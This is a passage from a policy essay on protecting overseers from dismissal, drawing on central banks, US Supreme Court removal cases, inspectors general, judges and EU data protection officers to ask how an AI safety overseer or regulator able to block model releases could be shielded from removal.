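Truman replaced McCabe with William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official who had negotiated the agreement. Martin firmly defended stable prices and stayed until 1970, although he had seemed a safe choice for the government. Nixon complained in 1969 that Martin always acted six months too late. Martin's background in government was a poor guide to his conduct, which is another reason for caution about scores based on biographies.

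Eccles could keep resisting because he kept his seat after losing the chair. An AI company could similarly separate the job of leading a safety team from membership of the committee that approves releases. If the chief executive replaced the team's leader, the former leader would still have a vote on releases.

### Changing the law

Governments can also weaken the legal protection itself. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan (2026) studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018, measuring populism by the language political parties used. When populism rose within a country, legal independence fell by about 4.6 points out of 100 on Romelli's index and 11.7 on Garriga's. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor before the term ended.

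They suggest that dismissal is risky because it is visible and can alarm investors and provoke resistance in parliament and the courts. Dismissal is also unnecessary if public criticism is enough to change interest rates. The large gap between the two estimates makes the size of the legal effect uncertain. Countries' average levels of populism did not explain the differences in their laws, so the result concerns what happens as populism grows within a country.

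Governments change the law much less often than they apply pressure. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, note that even populists seldom alter central bank statutes. Binder reports that about 1.5 per cent of central banks a year lost some legal independence between 2010 and 2012, while about 10 per cent faced pressure in an average year. Over a longer period, however, from 1972 to 2023, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque found that legal independence fell at some point in 76 of the 155 countries they studied, 15 of which had large reversals of earlier reforms.

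Argentina's government forced out the central bank's governor, Redrado, in 2010 to gain access to the bank's reserves, then changed the bank's charter in 2012. The new charter added growth and financial stability to the bank's goal of stable prices. It also ended the requirement to hold reserves against all the money the bank had issued, which let the government borrow more of the reserves.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

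The economist Bennett McCallum raised a more general objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), responding to proposals for contracts that would penalise central bankers for high inflation. The government would have to enforce such a contract, and it would still be tempted to let inflation rise. McCallum argued that delegation only moves the commitment problem to whoever can enforce or change the rule. For example, a government that will build dams once there are houses on a flood plain will also repeal a law against building them.

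The usual reply is that changing a rule can be slower, harder and more visible than changing a decision. The model from the first section shows why speed matters. With a protected conservative banker, inflation is 0.4 per cent and society's loss is 4.08. Suppose the government could take over the bank overnight, after people had set wages expecting 0.4 per cent inflation. It would choose inflation of about 1.5 per cent, output would rise, and the loss would fall to about 3.2.

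Now suppose the government must first pass a law, which takes long enough for people to renegotiate their wages. They know what the government will do with its new power, so they plan for 2 per cent inflation. Output stays at its normal level and the loss is 6. The government would have gained from an overnight change, but this slow, public one leaves it worse off, so it has no reason to begin.

This reply applies only to a government that wants to surprise people. A president who wants cheaper government borrowing, or who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, may still gain from a slow change. The reply also assumes that the change is slow and public, which was not the case when Turkey removed its governor's fixed term by decree.

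Delaying changes to the overseer's protection would not remove the temptation altogether, because an AI company does not need surprise to profit from a release. But the temptation is often strongest just before a launch. A company that must give public notice and wait six months to change the protection cannot use the change to release a model next week. McCallum's objection applies almost in full if the board can change the protection in an afternoon.

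## Can a government AI safety regulator be protected from dismissal?

In the United States, the head of a federal agency with the power to block an AI model almost certainly cannot be protected from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss, for any reason, the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. On the same day, it made an exception for the Federal Reserve. American states, Britain and the European Union can still protect such officials, but they have rarely done so for AI.

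### The president's power over regulators

The leading case had been Humphrey's Executor (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died before the Supreme Court ruled, but it found the dismissal unlawful, which allowed his estate to claim back pay. The Court reasoned that the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so the president did not need to control it.

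Congress then created dozens of agencies with similar protection. Courts at first applied the 1935 decision broadly and later narrowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

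Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot answer to voters for officials he is unable to remove. The FTC exercises that power when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues them in federal court. More generally, Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

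Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that presidents already had considerable influence over such agencies, because they often choose the chair and shape the budget, and can remove members who neglect their duties. She also warned that protections such as long terms and seats for both parties mean little if the president can dismiss anyone at will.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

President Joe Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025, William Pulte, who heads the federal agency that regulates housing finance, published a letter to the attorney general accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before joining the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, President Donald Trump demanded her resignation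 on social media. On 25 August, he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause, the first time a president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor.

Cook, who denies fraud, sued three days later. In September, Judge Jia Cobb ordered the Fed to keep her in her post during the case. Cobb reasoned that conduct before taking office could not count as cause and that Trump had given Cook no proper notice or hearing. An appeals court left the order in place. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, and the justices took more than nine months to decide, with Cook remaining a governor throughout.

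Pulte had also asked the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation. When the justices ruled, there was no sign of one moving forward, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

### What did the Court decide about Cook?

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 against suspending Cobb's order. Roberts again wrote for the majority, which rejected three government arguments because each would have reduced for-cause protection to little more than at-will employment.

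The government first argued that only the president can judge whether cause exists. The majority held that courts can review that judgement. Otherwise, a president could give any reason and the word "cause" would restrict nothing.

The two sides also disagreed about what "cause" means. The government thought it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook thought it covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. The majority found the government's test too lenient and Cook's too strict. It instead required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A court should ask whether the accusation shows unfitness or the president just wants a more agreeable replacement. The majority reasoned that if any past misstep were enough, governors would know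 it, and that knowledge would affect their votes.

Finally, the government argued that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office while the case continued, and could at most award back pay later. The majority disagreed, noting that a president could otherwise keep a governor out for a very long time without good cause.

The Court then decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice and a chance to respond. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention either, but the Court had said in 1901 and 1903 that officials with a fixed term were entitled to both, and it presumed that Congress knew this when it wrote the Act in 1913. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet these requirements, but she was not entitled to a trial, and an exchange of documents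 could be enough.

The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether the alleged conduct would be sufficient cause. It did not have the mortgage documents. Because it rejected Cook's narrow definition of cause, an official's conduct before taking office may count as cause in some cases. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor to Remain in Office* (2026) notes that the lower courts will develop the facts and the standard.

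Cook kept voting on interest rates while the courts considered her case, unlike Sanusi in Nigeria and Rimšēvičs in Latvia. A safety overseer's decision may matter only for a few weeks before a release, so the right to stay in the post during a dispute could matter more than a stricter definition of misconduct.

In a footnote, the majority also confirmed that the president can dismiss a federal official at any time during a fixed term if the law has no provision on dismissal.

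### A second attempt, with a hearing

The majority explicitly left Trump free to try again if he followed proper procedure, and he tried again within six weeks. The White House wrote to Cook that he was considering dismissing her over the same allegations, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*.

Cook replied in writing on 26 August that some documents had described one of the homes as a "vacation home", and that any errors were unintentional and did not justify dismissal. Rugaber (2026) points out in *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* that removing Cook would let Trump name a successor and give his appointees a majority on the board.

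In October, Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered a hearing at the White House on 5 November, writing that she "shall" attend (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). The committee later moved the hearing to 14 December. Cook had meetings in Europe before then, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026).

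On 17 November, Cook's lawyer said she had "no legal obligation" to appear and would not appear unless the process changed, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. The lawyer believes Trump has already made up his mind, Koroes reports. Cook was still serving as a governor in late November, when she gave a conference speech on the US economy.

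The majority in the June ruling required that she have a chance to respond but did not say that the person deciding must be impartial. It also accepted that a response might not have changed Trump's mind. If he dismisses her after the hearing, her best argument will probably be that the mortgage allegations do not meet the "substantial threshold". A hearing before the person who wants to remove the official mainly creates a record for a later court. Latvia's governor, by contrast, could put his case directly to judges outside his government's control.

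### Do the two rulings conflict?

The Fed writes rules for commercial banks and penalises those that break them. Under the general test in the Slaughter case, that is executive power, so the president should be able to dismiss the Fed's governors at will. The majority in the Cook case relied on history to avoid this result.

Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Both influenced the money supply, and private shareholders chose most of their directors. The president could appoint and remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The majority concluded that the founders wanted to protect monetary policy from political interference, and that the Fed continues this tradition.

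Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks were a poor precedent, because they had no government powers and did not regulate other banks. He alone argued that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She also asked whether all of the Fed's regulatory powers are connected to monetary policy, and whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies. She thought the Court should not have addressed the issue, because the government had not challenged the Fed's protection.

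Justice Elena Kagan had made a similar criticism in 2025, when the Court first distinguished the Fed from other agencies in a brief order. She wrote that the Fed's independence rests on the same foundations as theirs, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Kagan would have protected the other agencies too, while Barrett wanted to leave the Fed's status for another case.

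Barrett's questions are hard to answer from the majority opinion, which does not explain how close a historical parallel must be. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception. He feared that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause economic turmoil. That is a good reason to want an independent central bank, but it does not show why the Constitution would permit one while forbidding an independent regulator in another field where political control might also be dangerous.

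Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the exception depends on a small group of justices. Extending it to AI would require support from justices who have shown little interest in widening it.

### A federal regulator that could block models

Suppose Congress created an AI safety commission with five members, each serving seven years and removable only for misconduct. The commission would write testing standards, decide whether companies could release powerful models, and penalise those that released them without approval. It would do much of what the Court described as executive in the FTC's case, so the members' protection from removal would almost certainly fail.

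The closest existing model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Sotomayor listed it among the agencies the ruling is likely to bring under presidential control. Trump had already dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

Giving the commission more members or reserving seats for each party would not solve the problem, because the FTC had both features. Congress cannot reverse the ruling with an ordinary law, because the Court based it on the Constitution.

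The attempt to create an independent regulator could also backfire. When the Court strikes down a removal clause, it usually leaves the rest of the law in force. The commission would keep its power over AI releases, but the president could dismiss any member whose vote he or she disliked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in the Slaughter case, raised this concern about existing agencies, asking whether Congress would have given them so much power if it had known that presidents would control it. A president could press the commission to approve an ally's unsafe model, or to delay a safe one from a company that had criticised the government.

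Congress could guard against this by providing that the licensing power ends if a court strikes down the removal clause. But the country would then have no regulator able to block a model. Which outcome is worse depends on how much one trusts future presidents with that power, and drafters should make the choice deliberately.

### What options remain?

An adviser is easier to protect than a regulator. In the Slaughter case, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and that some bodies that investigate and inform might not be exercising executive power. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. Congress can, but only by impeachment or for reasons listed in law. In 1986, the Court held that because Congress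 could remove this official, the official could not carry out executive functions.

A similar AI evaluation office could test models and publish its findings, but it could not stop a release. Congress could probably require companies to give it access, but the more power the office had to punish companies that refused, the more it would look like an executive agency. Placing the office inside the executive branch would be riskier. Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations. The majority did not say whether she was right about the board.

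Congress could also try to use the Fed's exception by giving the Fed authority over AI. In a footnote to its Cook ruling, the Supreme Court said the ruling does not suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Approving language models seems to fit that description. The Fed might have a stronger legal position if it used its existing powers to restrict how banks use an unsafe model, but this would leave the model available to everyone else.

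A more modest option is to protect a technical expert instead of the head of the agency. In cases from 1886 and 1988, the Court allowed limits on the removal of some lower-ranking officials, and it did not overrule those cases in June. Congress might therefore create a chief model evaluator whom the agency's head could dismiss only for cause. The president could still remove the head at will, and the head could overrule the evaluator, so the protection would mainly help to get an honest test result on the record. It is uncertain how far the older cases still apply.

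States have much more freedom, because the rulings concern the powers of the US president. The federal Constitution largely lets each state decide how to divide power within its own government. California's constitution, for example, gives the state's utility commissioners six-year terms. The legislature may remove them for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, but only if two-thirds of each house agrees. California could give an AI regulator the same protection.

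California has not always chosen to protect its regulators from dismissal. Members of the board that runs its privacy agency, which has written rules on automated decisions, can be dismissed without cause by whoever appointed them. The larger legal risk for a state regulator is to its powers. Congress can override state law, and companies could argue that one state is regulating business across the whole country. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

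### Protecting the decision instead of the person

Congress might instead require the president to follow a procedure before dismissing a regulator. Slaughter's lawyers made a similar argument, that Congress could reasonably limit removal to certain causes and processes, but the majority rejected it. Courts would therefore probably strike down a compulsory hearing for the head of a licensing agency. Requiring the president only to publish the reasons for a dismissal would be less restrictive, and Congress already requires presidents to explain the removal of inspectors general. But the June rulings do not settle whether Congress could require the same for a regulator.

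Duties attached to the agency's decisions are much safer legally. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions. In 1983, the Supreme Court used this power to overturn the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the auto safety agency had not adequately explained the change. A new head of an AI agency who lifted a predecessor's block on a model would likewise have to explain why the model was now safe enough.

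Take the overseer from the first section who faces a 50 per cent chance of dismissal at a personal cost of 100, and who blocks only above a 12 per cent chance of serious harm because a compliant successor would lift the block. Now suppose that half of the blocks survive because the successor cannot justify lifting them. A block then lasts with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the overseer blocks if

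0.75(1,000q − 20) > 50

The threshold falls to about 8.7 per cent, and would fall to 7 per cent if every block survived. In this example, a duty to give reasons achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement without making the overseer harder to dismiss.

In practice, someone must be able to sue. The company that wants to release the model will not challenge the decision to allow it, and federal courts often turn away people who face only a general risk shared with everyone else. A lawsuit may also come too late, particularly if the company publishes the model's weights, which it cannot take back. A compulsory delay between lifting a block and releasing the model would allow more time to sue, but there might still be no one with the right to do so.

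| Option | Could it block a model? | Protection for the overseer | Legal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency | Yes | Almost certainly none | The Slaughter ruling |
| Adviser serving Congress | No | Strong against the president | Existing practice and a 1986 ruling |
| Adviser in the executive branch | No | Uncertain | Left open in 2026 |
| New AI powers for the Fed | Doubtful | For-cause, if a court allowed it | Inference, against a warning in the Cook ruling |
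| Protected expert below a removable head | No | Limited | Rulings from 1886 and 1988; their application to AI is inference |
| State regulator | Within the state, unless federal law prevents it | Whatever state law provides | Strong on dismissal, uncertain on power over models |
| Duty to justify lifting a block | Yes, through the agency | None for the person, some for the decision | Long-established administrative law |

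### Who can remove the heads of existing AI bodies?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with companies. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, within weeks of the change of president. That June, the commerce secretary renamed the institute and changed its mission without needing a new law.

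A director's job security depends on the type of appointment. A political appointee can lose the job at any time. A career official has civil service rights, but the department can usually transfer them to another post. Neither arrangement gives the director a protected term in that job.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar position inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its civil servants can challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, normally after two years of service. A tribunal can order reinstatement, but an employer can generally refuse and pay more compensation instead. Ministers could also change the institute's role or merge it with another body without dismissing anyone.

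Parliament could provide much stronger protection. Under Britain's 2018 data protection law, the monarch could remove the information commissioner only after both Houses of Parliament had asked for it. A minister first had to report that the commissioner was guilty of serious misconduct or no longer met the conditions for the job.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its director is an official with strong protection against dismissal, but the Commission can move senior officials to other work or retire them "in the interests of the service". Officials can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts.

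The director's job security is less important because the AI Act gives the power to restrict general-purpose models to the Commission. National governments cannot dismiss a commissioner, but they can ask the Court of Justice to remove one for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of office, much as with a central bank governor. The Commission's president, however, can require any commissioner to resign. The EU's power to block a model is therefore fairly well protected from any one government, but not from the Commission's leadership.

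### The European rule for data protection authorities

The EU gives data protection regulators protection from dismissal that its AI Office lacks. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, members of national authorities serve for at least four years, and a government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions required for the job. The wording closely follows the rule for central bank governors, even though these regulators investigate and fine private companies, powers that would now make them removable at will in the United States.

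A Hungarian case shows a weakness in the European approach. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. Hungary abolished his office at the end of 2011 and gave its work to a new authority with a different head. In April 2014, about five months before his term would have expired, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending it early, but Jóri did not return to the job.

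The General Data Protection Regulation made the grounds for dismissal explicit, but it did not give regulators the direct route to the Court of Justice that central bank governors have. A dismissed regulator must start in a national court or hope that the Commission sues the government. Direct appeal allowed the Court to cancel the ban on Rimšēvičs, which returned Latvia's governor to office, whereas in Jóri's case it could only declare that Hungary had broken the law. A rule for AI overseers that copied the grounds for dismissal but not the direct appeal would lack the remedy that Rimšēvičs had.

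### Removal clauses in AI laws

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already applies this protection indirectly to a few AI regulators. It requires countries to give oversight of certain high-risk systems, including many used in policing, border control and the courts, to data protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions. Those conditions include the limits on dismissal. The Act requires other national AI regulators to be independent but does not specify who may dismiss their heads or why.

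Two prominent American measures from 2025 instead place AI oversight under political appointees. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would be under the energy secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. New York's AI safety law places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints.

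California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, SB 53, creates no new regulator with a protected term, but it leaves financial penalties to the state's attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general, so the governor cannot dismiss one who sues an AI company. An elected attorney general still faces other pressures, including the need for campaign money, and the law does not give the office power to block a model's release in advance.

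## Does protection from dismissal work for judges, inspectors and compliance officers?

Legal protection seems to make judges and regulators more independent in practice. But the effect is modest for regulators, and for judges it depends on who appoints them as well as who can dismiss them. American inspectors general had weaker protection, and it did not save their jobs in 2025, even though a judge found that the president had broken the law. There is much less evidence on company compliance officers.

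Judges, inspectors and compliance officers resemble an AI safety overseer more than a central bank governor does. A judge or compliance officer tells a specific powerful person that they may not do a specific thing, whereas a governor sets one interest rate for a whole economy. Inspectors general and compliance officers also work inside the organisation they are meant to check, as a company's safety lead does.

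### Judges

For years, researchers disagreed about whether constitutional guarantees make judges independent in practice, with some studies finding a close relationship and others finding none. Melton and Ginsburg (2014) argued in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* that the guarantees do not work in isolation, so the right combination matters more than the number of guarantees.

Their information on the written rules came from the Comparative Constitutions Project, which codes the texts of national constitutions. They looked for six features:

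- a statement that the judiciary is independent
- appointment of judges for life
- protection of judges' salaries from cuts
- selection of the highest court's judges by a judicial council or by at least two separate bodies
- a removal procedure that an ordinary political majority cannot start, for example because it needs a supermajority in the legislature
- dismissal only for crimes, other misconduct or similar grounds

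They measured independence in practice with a score by the political scientists Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton, which combines several existing ratings into one estimate for each country and year. They then estimated which features, alone or together, went with higher scores.

Only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and they worked in combination. The other guarantees, including appointment for life, did not help. Adrian and colleagues similarly argued that a long term at a central bank offers little protection if the government can end it at will.

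Selection rules and removal rules might depend on each other to work. Suppose a judge will rule against the president only if she is independent-minded and not too afraid of dismissal to do so. With neither rule in place, each condition has a 30 per cent chance of being met. A good selection rule raises the first chance to 80 per cent, and a good removal rule does the same for the second.

| Rules in force | Judge is independent-minded | Such a judge dares to rule against the president | Chance of an independent ruling |
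|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Selection only | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Removal only | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Either rule alone adds 15 percentage points, but the two together add 55, which is more than the sum of their separate effects (30).

Ioannidou and colleagues found that better protection from dismissal for central bank governors was associated with more political appointments, which may help explain why central bank reforms have disappointed.

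Melton and Ginsburg found the strongest effect in authoritarian regimes and in places where other institutions can check the executive. In an established democracy, a president who dismisses judges has to face opposition parties, newspapers and voters, so judges are fairly safe even without constitutional protection. Judges under authoritarian rule have fewer of these defences, so a written rule makes more difference. But the rule works only if someone, such as a legislature or a rival faction of the ruling party, can insist on it, because a ruler whom nobody can restrain will ignore it.

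Similarly, the central bank reforms that Acemoglu and colleagues studied worked mainly where politicians faced moderate constraints. A company with a dominant founder is somewhat like the authoritarian case. A removal rule could do a lot of good there, provided some directors or a court can hold the founder to it.

The result for judges has two weaknesses. Ratings of judicial independence rely partly on expert opinion, and experts may rate judges as more independent because they know the constitution protects them. An authoritarian government may also adopt strict rules on removal only when it already intends to leave the courts alone, so the rules would reflect independence rather than cause it.

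### Regulators in Western Europe

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, asked the same question about independent regulators. They used new data on when 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in 17 countries took office and left. The agencies regulated fields such as energy, medicines, food safety and financial markets.

Hanretty and Koop scored agencies' independence in practice by averaging two measures borrowed from research on central banks, after putting them on the same scale. The first was the turnover rate of agency heads. The second, political vulnerability, was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a new agency head.

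The measure of independence on paper uses existing codings of each agency's statute, with the weight of each item estimated from the data. An item got more weight if it separated agencies with generally independent statutes from the rest. The rules on whether and why an agency's head could be dismissed were a fairly weak marker, with well under half the weight of a ban on holding other public offices. The overall score, like the central bank indices, is therefore mostly about things other than dismissal.

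The simple correlation between independence on paper and in practice was only 0.03. A relationship appeared only when Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law, the number of veto players and, in their fuller model, differences such as population. As with central banks, one possible reason is that the countries that most need strong statutes are the ones that pass them.

After these adjustments, an agency whose statute gave it one standard deviation more independence had a political vulnerability about 4 percentage points lower, which is a large difference relative to the average of 9 per cent. Its turnover rate was only about 0.02 changes a year lower, and this estimate was statistically significant only by a lenient test. At the average rate of 0.19 changes a year, a reduction of that size would keep a chief executive in office for about eight months longer.

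The rule of law mattered about twice as much as the statute for a regulator's independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for Greece's financial markets regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutory guarantees of independence in the sample. They still thought statutes were worth improving, because parliaments can rewrite them but have no simple way to improve the rule of law.

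The finding is not very robust. When new agency heads are counted within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six, the statute's effect narrowly fails even the lenient test.

The individual cases may be more useful than the averages. Clear dismissals were rare because most chief executives in trouble resigned first. Governments by far most often removed a chief executive by letting the term run out and appointing someone else. Portugal's government, for instance, did not reappoint the head of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, after he had argued with ministers over strict measures against former state-owned utilities. For-cause protection would not have helped him or Rajan in India.

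### Seventeen inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates a US government department from the inside, and reports to both the head of the department and Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of the main departments, with the Senate's consent, and may dismiss them for any reason, but the law requires the president to tell Congress at least 30 days beforehand and explain why. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places this protection between removal at will and removal only for cause.

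Congress introduced the 30-day notice in 2008. In 2020, President Trump gave notice before removing inspectors general, but said only that he had lost confidence in them. Senators from both parties objected that this was not enough of an explanation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*. Since 2022, the law has required "detailed and case-specific reasons". It also stops the president, in most circumstances, from putting an inspector general on leave during the 30 days. This makes it harder to avoid the notice period through suspension, which was an easy way around the Senate vote in Nigeria.

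Custom had protected inspectors general better than the law did. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 of them on his first day as president in 1981. After members of both parties complained, he renominated five. From then until 2025, new presidents left the inspectors general in place when they took office.

On 24 January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A two-sentence email from the White House personnel office gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and the dismissals took effect immediately. Their departments then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Trump had not notified Congress. Four days later, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley and Durbin (2025), wrote to demand the notice and the reasons for each removal. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs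 fired by Trump* reported that they had received no answer by September.

Eight of the officials sued in February. They asked Judge Ana Reyes to declare that the dismissals had no legal effect, let them return to work and award back pay. On 24 September 2025, Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them.

She reasoned that an injunction requires irreparable harm, and that the law guaranteed these officials only 30 days' notice and an explanation to Congress. If she returned them to office, Trump could send the notice the same day and lawfully remove them a month later. She had already said they might spend even that month on leave.

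Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided the Slaughter case. After that ruling, in July 2026, she told both sides to prepare requests for a final judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eighteen months after the dismissals, the eight officials had not got their jobs back or received any money.

Meanwhile, the Senate confirmed Trump's choice for inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, who had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) also reports that Trump replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices. One of them, at the Department of Education, had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts.

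### A right and a remedy

Trump violated the inspectors general's legal right, but they had no remedy that a court would order to give the violation consequences.

The rule was weak partly because it limited the procedure for dismissal but not the grounds. If the president can lawfully repeat the dismissal a month later, a court may see little point in reversing it. Lisa Cook was in a stronger position at the Federal Reserve, where the law also requires cause, so Trump could not be sure of removing her even after giving notice and a hearing.

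Another difficulty was that the notice was mainly for Congress's benefit, to give it time to find out what would happen to investigations already under way. But Congress was not a party to the lawsuit, and the Senate confirmed a replacement instead of insisting on the notice. A rule that a company must notify its board or a regulator before dismissing a safety overseer could fail in the same way if the board or regulator does nothing when the company gives no notice.

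A month's notice could help an AI overseer much more than it helped these officials. Thirty days is a small part of an inspector general's career, but it might be all the time a company takes to decide whether to release a model. To be useful, the rule would have to void any dismissal without notice and let the overseer keep the power to block a release until the 30 days end.

A prosecutor's recent case had a better outcome, though a slow one. In July 2025, the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a career federal prosecutor and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump regards as an enemy. Furman (2026) explains in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that civil service law lets the government remove such prosecutors "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond. In October 2026, 15 months after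 the dismissal, the judge ruled it unlawful and granted her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*.

Back pay does help, but only with the fear of dismissal. Take the overseer from the first section who faces a 50 per cent chance of dismissal at a personal cost of 100, and whose successor would lift any block. That overseer blocks a release only if the chance of serious harm is above 12 per cent. Suppose a court will certainly restore 80 of the 100 units eventually, so that the cost is 20. The condition becomes

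0.5(1000q − 20) > 0.5 × 20

and the threshold falls to 4 per cent. The overseer is now much more willing to block a dangerous model. But half the time, the company still dismisses the overseer and releases the model anyway, and the money arrives afterwards.

### Data protection officers

Many organisations in the European Union must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data and advises them on the law. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing" them. The officer also reports directly to top management.

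Article 38(3) forbids one bad reason for dismissal and permits all the others, so it is not for-cause protection in the strict sense. The difference matters most when a company has two motives or claims a different one. Under a for-cause rule, the company has to prove misconduct or some other accepted ground, whereas under Article 38(3) alone it can point to a reorganisation or a smaller budget, and the dispute is then about its managers' real motives.

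In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice considered whether a country may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strongly than the General Data Protection Regulation does. Leistritz, a German company, had dismissed its head of legal affairs less than six months after also making her its data protection officer. It said it was outsourcing both jobs in a restructuring. German law, which is stricter than the Regulation, requires "just cause" to dismiss an officer whom the company was obliged to appoint. This means a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and the lower German courts had held that a restructuring did not qualify.

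The Court held that a country may give data protection officers extra protection from dismissal, as long as the national rule does not undermine the Regulation's aims. A country could not, for example, forbid a company from dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary skills or was not doing the job properly. The Court also read Article 38(3) fairly broadly, as covering any decision that ends the officer's duties or puts the officer at a disadvantage because of them. But it saw the article's purpose as protecting the officer's independence, rather than regulating the whole employment relationship.

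The company in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) had a better argument for removing its data protection officer. He also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and the company said the two positions conflicted. The regional data protection authority had asked the company to remove him from the data protection role. The Court of Justice held that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later upheld the removal.

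The two judgments deal with opposite risks. A company can get rid of an awkward officer by reorganising the department if restructuring is an acceptable reason for removal, but it can't replace an officer with a serious conflict of interest if no reason is acceptable. A safety lead who also ran a product team would have much the same conflict as the officer in Dresden, so a removal rule would need to allow removal in such cases.

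German law protects data protection officers' jobs more firmly than the EU rule does, but gives them no more power. They can advise, monitor and contact the regulator, but cannot veto what the company does with data. Companies may find such an officer easier to tolerate than an overseer who can stop a product. The court cases concern only officers who lost their posts and sued, so they are poor evidence on whether protected officers speak up more often.

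### Chief risk officers

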